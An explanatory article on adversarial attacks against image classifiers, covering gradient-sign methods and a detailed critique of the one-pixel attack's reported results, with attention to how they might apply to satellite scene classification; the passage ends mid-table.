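# Small and single-pixel adversarial perturbations against satellite image classifiers

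## How a classifier labels a satellite image, and what counts as a small change

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image, intended to make a trained classifier give it the wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Some perturbations shift every pixel too slightly for a person to notice. Others strongly change only a few pixels, or just one in the case of the one-pixel attack. Researchers found the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, on handwritten digits and ordinary photographs. Much the same networks classify satellite and airborne images, but these images differ from ordinary photographs in sensor, scale and processing, so results from photographs may not carry over.

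These are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input when the model is in use and leaves the model unchanged. Data poisoning instead corrupts the examples a model learns from.

### The images

Satellite images are far too large for a classifier to process at once, so people cut them into small tiles. In scene classification, the classifier gives each whole tile one label, such as airport or forest. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *AID*, contrast this with the older practice of labelling every pixel separately, which stops working well as images get sharper. A single pixel in a very sharp image may show only part of a roof or car, which is little help in deciding whether the place is a school or a factory.

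An image's sharpness depends on its ground sample distance, the width on the ground, in metres, that one pixel represents. A photograph has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Multispectral sensors record several bands of wavelength, and hyperspectral sensors record tens to hundreds. The European Sentinel-2 satellites record 13 bands. *EuroSAT* (Helber, Bischke and colleagues, 2017) lists their resolutions as 10 m for blue, green, red and one near-infrared band, 20 m for six others, and 60 m for three used mainly to correct for the atmosphere. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwaves and records the echoes, so its pixel values don't represent colour. Some datasets include both radar and optical images, such as BigEarthNet-MM, which has more than 590,000 patches pairing Sentinel-1 radar with Sentinel-2 optical images (*Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*,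 2026).

Five datasets are the usual ones for scene classification.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Image size in pixels | Ground sample distance | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UC Merced | 2,100 | 21 | 256 × 256 | about 0.3 m | US Geological Survey aerial images |
| AID | 10,000 | 30 | 600 × 600 | 0.5 to 8 m | Google Earth |
| NWPU-RESISC45 | 31,500 | 45 | 256 × 256 | about 0.2 to 30 m for most classes | Google Earth |
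| EuroSAT | 27,000 | 10 | 64 × 64 | 10 m in the sharpest bands | Sentinel-2 |
| fMoW | 1,047,691 | 63 | varies | varies, listed for each image | DigitalGlobe satellites |

The first three datasets are old but still used. *RSJEV* (2026), a paper on classifying scenes with multimodal language models, uses all of them as its benchmarks. According to *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022), a few classes in NWPU-RESISC45, including island, lake and mountain, have coarser resolution than the range in the table.

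Images in *Functional Map of the World* (fMoW; Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) vary in size and resolution. They come from four satellite systems, and the dataset records the ground sample distance of each image. The paper's classifier receives a box around a building or site, with some of its surroundings, and trains on crops of 224 × 224 pixels. *SatMAE* (2022) collected Sentinel-2 images of fMoW locations, which averaged only about 45 by 60 pixels.

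UC Merced consists of images taken from an aircraft, not a satellite, as Helber and colleagues note. *Remote Sensing Scene Classification with Masked Image Modeling (MIM)* (2023) explains that Google Earth, the source of AID and NWPU-RESISC45, overlays both satellite images and aerial photographs on one globe. Attacks on these three of the five datasets therefore alter sharp, processed colour pictures, which resemble ordinary photographs much more than the 13-band output of Sentinel-2 does. Helber and colleagues similarly criticised datasets of this kind as a poor basis for real work with Sentinel-2.

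Satellite classifiers, however, are often built from networks first trained on photographs. Helber and colleagues took ResNet-50, a widely used image network already trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on EuroSAT. It reached 98.57% accuracy using only the red, green and blue bands. Christie and colleagues also started from ImageNet weights. If the weakness to small perturbations comes from how such networks compute, we should expect it in their satellite versions too.

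### From pixel values to a label

Take a EuroSAT tile in red, green and blue. It is a list of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, each between 0 and 255 in ordinary 8-bit storage. The network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values by zero. The last layer produces one score for each class. These scores, the logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With k classes and scores z₁ to zₖ, class i gets

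pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)).

Every pᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and they sum to 1, so people treat them as probabilities. The classifier's label is the class with the largest pᵢ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes this standard set-up. The confidence in a label is the probability that the classifier assigns to it. The formula does not guarantee that labels given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

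The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged, because the ratio pᵢ/pⱼ is exp(zᵢ − zⱼ). In an invented example with three classes, a tile of a river gets scores of 4 for river, 2 for highway and 0 for forest. A perturbation then lowers the river score and raises the highway score by the same amount, first by 0.6 and then by 1.2.

| Shift in the two scores | River score | Highway score | River confidence | Highway confidence | Label |
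| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 4.0 | 2.0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | river |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 67.4% | 30.3% | river |
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 39.2% | 58.4% | highway |

The first shift lowers the classifier's confidence by almost 20 points but leaves the label unchanged, so anyone who reads only the label would miss it. The second shift changes the label. Between them, at a shift of exactly 1, the river and highway scores are equal and the tile sits on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the top label changes. Papers on attacks report both changes in confidence, which may mean the image has moved towards a boundary, and changes of label, which mean it has crossed one.

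Researchers can estimate how far an image is from the nearest boundary. *DeepFool* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a given image as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the image's label, and provides a method for approximating it.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which measure how each score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value. Carlini and Wagner assume this kind of access. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, but can still train their own model, called a surrogate, craft a perturbation on it and apply that perturbation to the target. This works to the extent that perturbations have transferability, meaning that those crafted on one model also fool another.

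An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. In the example above, either highway or forest would satisfy an untargeted attacker. An attacker who needs forest has to close a gap of four points instead of two, and will usually need a larger perturbation.

The success rate is the share of attacked images whose label changes as the attacker wants, and it means little without knowing which images were counted. If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test images right and an attack flips 400 of those, the attack succeeded on 50% of the images that the classifier had right. Counting every image that ends up with a wrong label gives 60%, because that includes the 200 images that were wrong before the attack and stayed wrong. Carlini and Wagner note the same problem. If a classifier is only 80% accurate, the easiest wrong label for the remaining 20%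 of images requires no change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) avoid this problem in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. To measure how many adversarial examples stop working after someone prints and photographs them, they count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, and r = x′ − x is the perturbation. Researchers mostly use three measures of the size of r.

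- The L0 size is the number of pixels that changed, however much they changed.
- The L2 size is the Euclidean length of r: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value.

A grey image of 4 × 4 pixels with values from 0 to 255 is enough to see them disagree.

| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all 16 pixels up by 2 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
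| one pixel up by 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| one pixel up by 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Raising all 16 pixels by 2 is a dense perturbation that changes each pixel only slightly. The changes to one pixel are sparse perturbations, and sparse attacks commonly have no limit on how much they can change a pixel. The perturbations in the top two rows are equally large when measured by L2 alone.

In colour images, L0 can count either pixels or individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, and a one-pixel attack is counted the same way. On a 13-band tile, this convention would let an attacker change 13 values and have them count as one pixel. A change that is small in one measure can also be large in another. Turning a single EuroSAT pixel from black to white has an L2 size of about 442, while changing all 12,288 values of the tile by 2 has an L2 size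 of about 222.

None of the three accurately measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. This is even less clear for satellite images, because a person viewing a multispectral tile on a screen typically sees only three of its bands at a time. A smaller problem is that some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second.

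### Why faint changes add up

The 2013 finding came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 size, that makes the classifier output l while keeping all pixel values in the permitted range. Finding it exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. This worked on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, then the standard photograph classifier, label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

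In their comparison with random noise, the classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable to people. Perturbations crafted for the specific model brought accuracy to zero with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested the adversarial digits made for each of six models on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%, so the attacks transferred, but very unevenly. One of the six models was a deliberately weakened linear classifier that got 21.2% of its training digits wrong with no attack, so its 22.7% error rate on another model's adversarial digits is little evidence of transfer.

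Why should a tiny change in the right direction do so much? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an answer that needs nothing exotic about neural networks. Consider a linear score, w·x, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Add a perturbation η and the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

Now limit every value of η to at most e in size. The largest possible increase comes from moving each value by the full e in the direction of its weight, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so η = e · sign(w). Each term of w·η is then e times the absolute value of a weight, and the score rises by

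e · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the average absolute weight is m and the image has n values, the effect is e·m·n. It grows in proportion to n, even though the limit e does not depend on n.

Suppose the classifier for the river tile is linear, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the weights for highway minus those for river have an average absolute value of 0.01 (an invented figure). Over the tile's 12,288 values, these absolute differences add up to about 123. River leads highway by 2 points. Moving every value by 4 levels out of 255, each in the direction that favors highway, closes the gap by 1.93, which leaves river barely ahead. With 5 levels the gap closes by 2.41 and the label flips. If each value moved by 5 levels up or down at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the gap would typically shift by about 0.02. On a 256 × 256 tile with the same average weight, a single level in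 the right direction would be more than enough to flip the label. A model trained on larger tiles may well have smaller weights, though, which would make the attack harder than in this example.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the explanation to hold. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to another and found more switches along the adversarial direction than along random ones. This contradicts the strict form of the explanation, which requires an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same linear piece. A weaker form could survive, because a function can pass through many linear pieces and still climb fairly steadily. The question remains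 open, and theoretical work on adversarial perturbations continues with papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Attack methods based on the linear explanation succeed even though the explanation is disputed.

### The gradient-sign attacks

To get from a linear score to a real network, replace the score by the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a softmax classifier it is usually J(x, y) = −log p(y), where p(y) is the confidence in the correct label y. A higher loss is the same thing as lower confidence in the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises with each input value, and close to x the loss behaves approximately like a linear function with the gradient as its weights:

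J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(x, y).

The best perturbation with no value larger than ε is therefore, by the argument just given, ε times the sign of the gradient. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, so the attack takes about as much computation as a training step. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the gradient step instead of adding it.

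On the MNIST handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple softmax classifier mislabel 99.9% of test images with ε = 0.25, a noticeable change equal to a quarter of the full pixel range. A more capable network mislabeled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, so these images were generally well past the decision boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the size of the change by noting that MNIST digits are practically black and white and stay readable. Their photograph example used a much smaller change, with ε equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

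Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs against the Inception v3 network. Even the smallest ε they tried, 2 out of 255, roughly halved the share of images that the network labelled correctly. Raising ε further made almost no difference until about 32. FGSM takes a single step in a direction set by the gradient at the original image, and that direction becomes less reliable as the step gets larger. The step raises the loss, but it changes the label only if it crosses a decision boundary.

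The obvious repair is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is the basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues:

x₀ = x, and xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and within the valid pixel range. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and, for ε = 8, ten steps. Below an ε of about 48, BIM fooled the network more often than FGSM did, with less visible damage to the image.

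Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, generalises this:

x₀ = x + a random perturbation within the limit, and xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) ).

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces the result with the nearest image in the allowed set. If the allowed set is an L-infinity limit, projection is the same as clipping, and BIM is PGD without the random start. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library of attacks and defences, implements BIM this way. The random start lets an attacker try again from a different starting point if a run fails.

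The starting point has little effect on the loss that PGD reaches. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, though they acknowledge that their experiments cannot rule out rare, far more damaging perturbations that PGD misses.

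FGSM, BIM and PGD spread their changes over the whole image and need gradients, either from the target model or from a surrogate. An attacker without gradients from either can still submit altered images to the target and see how its outputs change, which is how the one-pixel attack works.

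## The one-pixel attack on ordinary photographs

An attacker who sees only a classifier's output probabilities can change the label of some photographs by altering a single pixel. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) tested this on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and larger ones from ImageNet. They revised the paper several times before it appeared in a journal in 2019, and some of its best-known numbers come from versions they later replaced.

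### One pixel, any colour

The attacker has an image x and a wrong class they want the classifier to output. They look for the perturbation e that solves

maximise f_adv(x + e), subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ 1.

Here f_adv is the classifier's confidence in the wrong class, and ‖e‖₀ is the L0 size, counted in pixels. In a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 photograph, the one-pixel attack can change one of the 1,024 pixels to any colour.

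Su and colleagues picture an image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. A dense attack searches a small region around that point in all directions. A one-pixel attack moves along only one axis at a time, but as far as the range of colours allows.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, each of which can take 256³ colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes, too many to try them all. Gradients are less useful than usual, even to an attacker who has them, because they describe the effect of tiny changes and this attack makes a large change to one pixel. Su and colleagues therefore used a search method that needs only the classifier's outputs.

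### Differential evolution, step by step

The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, a method Storn and Price published in 1997. It keeps a list of candidate solutions and improves the list by combining candidates. In the attack, each candidate is five numbers that give the pixel's position (x, y) and its new color (R, G, B).

1. Draw 400 random candidates. Every position in the image is equally likely, and each colour value comes from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
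2. Score each candidate. Change its pixel in a fresh copy of the image, submit the copy to the classifier and read off the confidence in the target class. That confidence is the candidate's fitness.
3. Make 400 children. For each child, pick three candidates r1, r2 and r3 at random and compute r1 + 0.5 · (r2 − r3), separately for each of the five numbers.
4. Score each child and compare it with the candidate at the same place in the list. Keep the fitter of the two.
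5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for at most 100 generations, and stop early if the confidence in the target class passes 90%.

Here is one child, computed from three invented candidates.

| | x | y | R | G | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r1 | 12 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 90 |
| r2 | 18 | 10 | 250 | 120 | 30 |
| r3 | 10 | 14 | 130 | 60 | 110 |
| half of (r2 − r3) | 4 | −2 | 60 | 30 | −40 |
| child | 16 | 18 | 260 | 70 | 50 |

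An 8-bit image can't store a red value of 260, so the program has to bring it back into range, for instance by cutting it to 255. Su and colleagues don't describe this step.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat, the target class is dog, and this is child number 7. The attacker gives pixel (16, 18) the colour (255, 70, 50) and submits the image to the classifier, which returns 31% for dog. The attacker replaces candidate number 7 with the child if that candidate had reached only 22%, but discards the child if the candidate had reached 35%. The child is compared only with candidate number 7, not with the other 399, so a mediocre candidate in a little-explored corner of the image can survive for many generations. This keeps the list varied, which Su and colleagues give as a reason to expect better solutions than from a search that always moves uphill from one starting point.

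The subtraction in step 3 sets the size of the search steps. Early on, the candidates are spread all over the image, so r2 − r3 is large and children land far from r1. Once many candidates have gathered around one promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search automatically becomes finer. The formula in the February 2018 version by Su and colleagues has a plus sign in place of the minus, presumably a misprint. With a plus sign, the child in the table would be (26, 32, 390, 130, 160), and children in general would drift towards one corner of the image and out of the colour range.

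For an untargeted attack, the attacker can instead score candidates by the classifier's confidence in the correct class and keep whichever candidate scores lower. They can also run a targeted attack on each wrong class and see whether any succeeds. Su and colleagues used both approaches in different experiments.

The attack needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients. If the classifier returned only its top label, every candidate that failed to flip the label would score the same, and the search would have no basis for choosing among them. Su and colleagues call their attack "semi-black-box" for this reason. They plotted the search for 30 CIFAR-10 photographs on which the attack succeeded. The classifier's confidence in the correct class fell smoothly from generation to generation for some photographs and dropped abruptly between two generations for others.

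### Success rates

Su and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. AllConv consists almost entirely of layers of these filters, Network in Network (NiN) adds filters one pixel wide, and VGG16 is deeper. For ImageNet, they attacked a public copy of AlexNet.

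"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" tested the attack on CIFAR-10 networks using two sets of test images, one from a Kaggle competition and one from the original dataset.

| Test images | Network | Images attacked | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Average confidence in the wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | AllConv | 500 | 19.82% | 68.71% | 79.40% |
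| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | NiN | 500 | 23.15% | 71.66% | 75.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | VGG16 | 500 | 16.48% | 63.53% | 67.67% |
| CIFAR-10, original | AllConv | 500 | 3.41% | 22.60% | 56.57% |
| CIFAR-10, original | NiN | 500 | 4.78% | 35.20% | 60.08% |
| CIFAR-10, original | VGG16 | 500 | 5.63% | 31.40% | 53.58% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 105 | not tested | 16.04% | 22.91% |

The targeted rates on the original CIFAR-10 come from a separate set of 300 images. The attack is tried nine times on each image, once for each wrong class, and the targeted rate is the share of all these attempts that succeed.

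The 67.97% in the abstract is the unweighted average of the three Kaggle rates. The same average for the original CIFAR-10 is 29.7%, but the abstract omits this figure and says only that the original dataset shows "the same vulnerability".

### Why the two versions of CIFAR-10 give such different results

Kaggle's CIFAR-10 test set has 300,000 images. According to the tutorial *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, only 10,000 of them count towards the score. The other 290,000 are there to stop people from cheating by labelling the test set by hand. A random draw of 500 images would therefore include about 17 scored ones.

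Su and colleagues found duplicates, rotations, clipping, blur and stray bad pixels in the Kaggle images, though Kaggle has not released the procedure that produced them. They present this as a realistic test because images in practice also contain unknown noise. But the network is probably less confident about blurred or rotated photographs, and lower confidence in the correct label generally means that an image is closer to the decision boundary. The stray bad pixels also mean that some images had already undergone something like a random few-pixel change before the attack.

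Su and colleagues also counted successes differently on the two datasets. On the original CIFAR-10, they attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. On the Kaggle set, they attacked every image they drew and treated the network's prediction as the true label. A misclassified image did not automatically count as a success, because the attack still had to change its label. But such images are often close to a decision boundary, and in some cases an attack may have counted as a success for changing a wrong label into the right one.

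The degraded images probably explain more of the gap than the misclassified images do. AllConv's accuracy was 85.6%, which suggests that it misclassified about 14.4% of the images. Even if the attack flipped every one of those, it would still have to flip about 63% of the correctly classified images to reach 68.71% overall, nearly three times the 22.60% it managed on the original dataset. For misclassified images to explain the whole gap, AllConv would have to misclassify about 60% of the Kaggle images. Su and colleagues likewise point to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on the original images to explain the gap.

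They also retrained the networks for the second test, after small modifications to AllConv and NiN, so the images, the counting method and the networks all changed. No experiment in the paper separates their effects. How an untargeted attack is run, at least, seems to make little difference. The Kaggle rates come from nine targeted attacks on each image, and the same procedure on the original CIFAR-10 gave 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, close to the rates from direct untargeted attacks.

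The drop in confidence from the Kaggle images to the original ones is at least partly due to different stopping rules. The search on the Kaggle images continued until the target class reached 90% or the generations ran out, while the search on the original images stopped as soon as the target class overtook the original class. Stopping just past the boundary will produce confidences not far above 50%.

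The ranking of the networks also changed. VGG16 was the hardest to fool on the Kaggle images, and AllConv was the hardest on the original ones. With 500 images, the sampling error on the original rates is about 4 percentage points either way. The difference between NiN and VGG16 could therefore easily be due to chance, but AllConv's lower rate probably isn't.

The rates from 22.60% to 35.20% are better for comparison with satellite images, because they measure how often the attack changed a correct classification. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a follow-up that kept the same search settings, also counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

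### The ImageNet test

The ImageNet experiment was much smaller, using 105 photographs resized to 227 × 227 pixels. Su and colleagues ran an untargeted attack that lowered the classifier's confidence in the correct class. The search stopped when that confidence fell below 5%, and the attack counted as a success if another class then ranked higher.

The attack succeeded on 16.04% of the photographs. With 105 images, the usual margin of error for a proportion, 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 23%. The number of images is a little uncertain, because no whole number of successes out of 105 gives 16.04%, although 17 out of 106 does. Su and colleagues give the same 16.04% for 150 images in an intermediate version, which would make the interval about 10% to 22%.

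AlexNet was also a weak classifier by the time of this experiment. It labelled 57.3% of test images correctly, so a random sample of 105 would contain about 45 that it already misclassified before the attack. Su and colleagues don't say whether they excluded such images. If they included them, the 16.04% isn't a rate for correctly classified images alone, and it isn't comparable with the results on the original CIFAR-10.

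The average confidence of 22.91% is low for a winning label. Su and colleagues explain that their search only tried to lower the confidence of the correct class, not to raise that of any other. They overstate the effect when they describe AlexNet's output after the attack as nearly uniform across the 1,000 classes, since a uniform output would give each class 0.1%, and 22.91% is more than 200 times that. The description fits the February 2018 version better, where the average confidence was 5.53%. In that version, the attack fooled AlexNet on 41.22% of 600 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Su and colleagues do not explain in the final version why the success rate fell from 41% to 16%, but they do warn that resizing the photographs differently could change it.

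The experiment can't show whether larger images protect a classifier. A 227 × 227 ImageNet photograph has 50 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 one, but Su and colleagues kept the search budget the same because of time constraints. With 400 candidates and 100 generations, a search tests at most about 40,000 changes, which is 39 per pixel on a CIFAR-10 photograph and fewer than one per pixel on an ImageNet photograph. The lower success rate on ImageNet may partly reflect a search that never reached most of the image. The network, the number of classes and the quality of the photographs also differed. A EuroSAT tile, with 4,096 pixels, is between the two in size and much closer to CIFAR-10.

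### The figures that spread

Many readers will know this attack for its reported success rate of 70.97% and average confidence of 97.47%. Two early surveys, *Adversarial Examples* (2017) and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), took these figures from an early version of the paper, and later revisions lowered both figures.

| Version | Success on CIFAR-10, average of three networks | Average confidence |
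| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version, as the two surveys cite it | 70.97% | 97.47% |
| February 2018 | 68.36% | 73.22% |
| Final | 67.97% | 74.03% |

An even earlier abstract, circulated in October 2017 as *One-Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), gave a success rate of 73.8% and a confidence of 98.7%. The success rate changed little over these revisions, but the confidence fell by more than 20 points. Quoting 97.47% therefore overstates the network's confidence in its wrong answers, since the final figures for CIFAR-10 range from about 54% to 79%, depending on the images and the network.

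The February 2018 version describes its images as the CIFAR-10 test dataset and reports rates of 68.71% for AllConv and 63.53% for VGG16. The final version reports the same two rates for the Kaggle images, so the early figures probably come from the degraded images too. Survey writers and other readers at the time could not have known about this problem, because they did not have the much lower rates on the original dataset for comparison.

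### Three pixels, five pixels and thirty

Su and colleagues also let the attack change three or five pixels in each Kaggle image. Each candidate then has 15 or 25 numbers instead of five, and the search is otherwise the same.

| Pixels changed | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (AllConv) | 19.82% | 68.71% | 79.40% |
| 3 (AllConv) | 40.57% | 86.53% | 79.17% |
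| 5 (AllConv or NiN) | 44.00% | 86.34% | 77.09% |

Going from one pixel to three doubled the targeted success rate. Going from three to five raised it only slightly and didn't raise the untargeted rate. That last step is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about the network. Both experiments used AllConv according to the text, but the five-pixel one used NiN according to a table caption. Searching 25 numbers is also harder than searching 15 with the same budget, so the five-pixel attack may have needed more time. The paper reports no three- or five-pixel results for the original CIFAR-10, where extra pixels would be more informative because the one-pixel attack usually fails.

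Su and colleagues compare the one-pixel rates on the original CIFAR-10 with those of two older attacks. A local search by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan fooled NiN on 97.89% of images by changing 33 pixels, about 3% of the photograph, and a VGG network on 97.98% by changing 30. FGSM, which changes all 1,024 pixels, reached 93.67% and 90.93%, and the one-pixel attack reached 35.20% and 31.40%. According to the table's caption, one pixel is enough for most natural images. That matched the rates in the February 2018 version of the table, 72.85% and 63.53%, but Su and colleagues kept the sentence after replacing those rates with the lower ones.

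### Which labels turn into which

In targeted attacks on the Kaggle images, changing one pixel could move the average photograph to 1.8 other classes on AllConv, 2.1 on NiN and 1.5 on VGG16. The averages on the original CIFAR-10 are far lower, between 0.3 and 0.5, largely because the attack could not move most images to any other class. It could often move the remaining images to more than one. On VGG16, 91 of the 300 images changed label in at least one of their nine targeted attacks, and the reported success rate of 5.63% corresponds to 152 successes, or an average of about 1.7 wrong classes for each of those 91 images.

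The attack succeeds most often between similar classes. Changing a cat's label to dog is much easier than changing it to automobile, and the cat-dog pair stood out in tests on both versions of the dataset. In one extreme case, changing a single pixel in a photograph of a dog could make AllConv assign any of the nine other labels, each with nearly 100% confidence. Su and colleagues describe such cases as rare.

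The attack works about equally well in both directions between most pairs of classes, with a few exceptions. On the original CIFAR-10, ships often became airplanes but airplanes seldom became ships. On the Kaggle images, it was easy to make NiN misclassify ships but hard to make it classify other images as ships. Su and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this comes from the shape of the region of images that the network classifies as ships. If the region is long and thin, every ship in it is close to an edge, so a small change can easily move it out, but a change to an image outside the region will rarely move it in. The exceptions also differed from network to network, so an attacker could not count on finding the same weak class in a network they hadn't studied.

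### A single pixel, but a strong change

On average, the successful attacks changed each colour value of the chosen pixel by 123 levels out of 255 on AllConv, 133 on NiN, 145 on VGG16 and 158 on AlexNet. A change of 123 levels in all three values of one pixel has an L2 norm of 213, about the same as changing every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 4 levels.

One would expect this search to produce strong changes, because the fitness ignores how far the new colour is from the old one. The starting candidates also lean towards extremes. With a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127, nearly a third of the initial colour values fall below 0 or above 255, and they become exactly 0 or 255 if the program clips them to the valid range.

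Su and colleagues propose measuring how noticeable an attack is by the number of pixels it changes, arguing that no earlier method could guarantee an invisible change, but they did not show the images to people. A bright red dot is easy to see against a blue sky, even in a small picture, but may pass for part of the scene in a flower bed. Su and colleagues don't expect their attack to escape detection by smoothing filters much better than other sparse attacks do.

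### What the search costs, and how much it adds

Each candidate takes one query to the classifier. Su and colleagues report an average of 16,000 queries for AllConv, 12,400 for NiN, 20,000 for VGG16 and 25,600 for AlexNet, or between 31 and 64 generations. The February 2018 version gives the same averages, although it used a stopping threshold of 50% for targeted attacks instead of 90% and a different set of ImageNet photographs. The averages may be left over from those older experiments, so they are best read as rough estimates. An untargeted result on the Kaggle images also took nine searches per photograph, or up to about 360,000 queries.

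The one-pixel attack needs the classifier's full probabilities for thousands of nearly identical images. Researchers who run the network on their own computers can get these easily, but an outside attacker would need a classifier that returns them and keeps answering. Su and colleagues expect a longer search or a larger list of candidates to raise the success rate, but either would take more queries and make the attack even harder for an outsider.

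They also tested whether differential evolution works better than random search on the Kaggle images. Random search repeatedly picks a pixel and a colour at random and keeps the best result.

| Network | Differential evolution | Random search | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% | 19.01 |
| NiN | 71.66% | 41.72% | 29.94 |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 47.96 |

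Random search does surprisingly well on AllConv and NiN, and Su and colleagues conclude that pixels which can change the label are quite common in these networks. Judging how common requires knowing how many tries random search had, but the paper gives two conflicting figures, first 100 tries per image and then the same 80,000 evaluations for both methods. The second figure is also inconsistent with their differential evolution, which stops at about 40,000 evaluations.

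The conclusion depends on whether random search had 100 or 80,000 tries per photograph. A photograph has an even chance of flipping within 100 random tries if about 0.7% of all possible one-pixel changes flip it. With 80,000 tries, about 0.0009% is enough. If the budget was 100, then at least about 0.7% of one-pixel changes flip AllConv's label for roughly half of the Kaggle photographs, and the comparison is unfair to random search, which had a tiny fraction of the queries. If the budget was 80,000, the comparison is less favorable to differential evolution, but the changes that flip a label may be extremely rare, and random search may have found them only because it had so many tries. Under either reading, the low rate on VGG16 suggests that these changes are rarer there. Su and colleagues ran no random search on the original CIFAR-10, so their work doesn't show how much of the 22.60% to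 35.20% an attacker could get by guessing.

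## Why one pixel can be enough, and when it is not

A faint change to a whole image works because thousands of small effects add up. A one-pixel attack lacks this advantage, which grows with the size of the image.

### One pixel against the whole image

Take a linear score again, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and suppose that all its weights have the same size m. The image has P pixels with c values each. Moving every value by e in the helpful direction changes the score by e · m · c · P. Moving a single pixel over its full range, for example from black to white, changes it by at most m · c. The dense perturbation therefore moves the score

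(e · m · c · P) / (m · c) = e · P

times as far. The number of values per pixel cancels out, so the ratio is the same for a colour photograph and for a 13-band Sentinel-2 tile with equally many pixels. The table uses e = 8/255.

| Image size | Pixels | Dense effect divided by one-pixel effect | Dense change with the same effect as one pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 32 | 0.25 levels out of 255 |
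| 64 × 64 (EuroSAT) | 4,096 | 129 | 0.06 levels |
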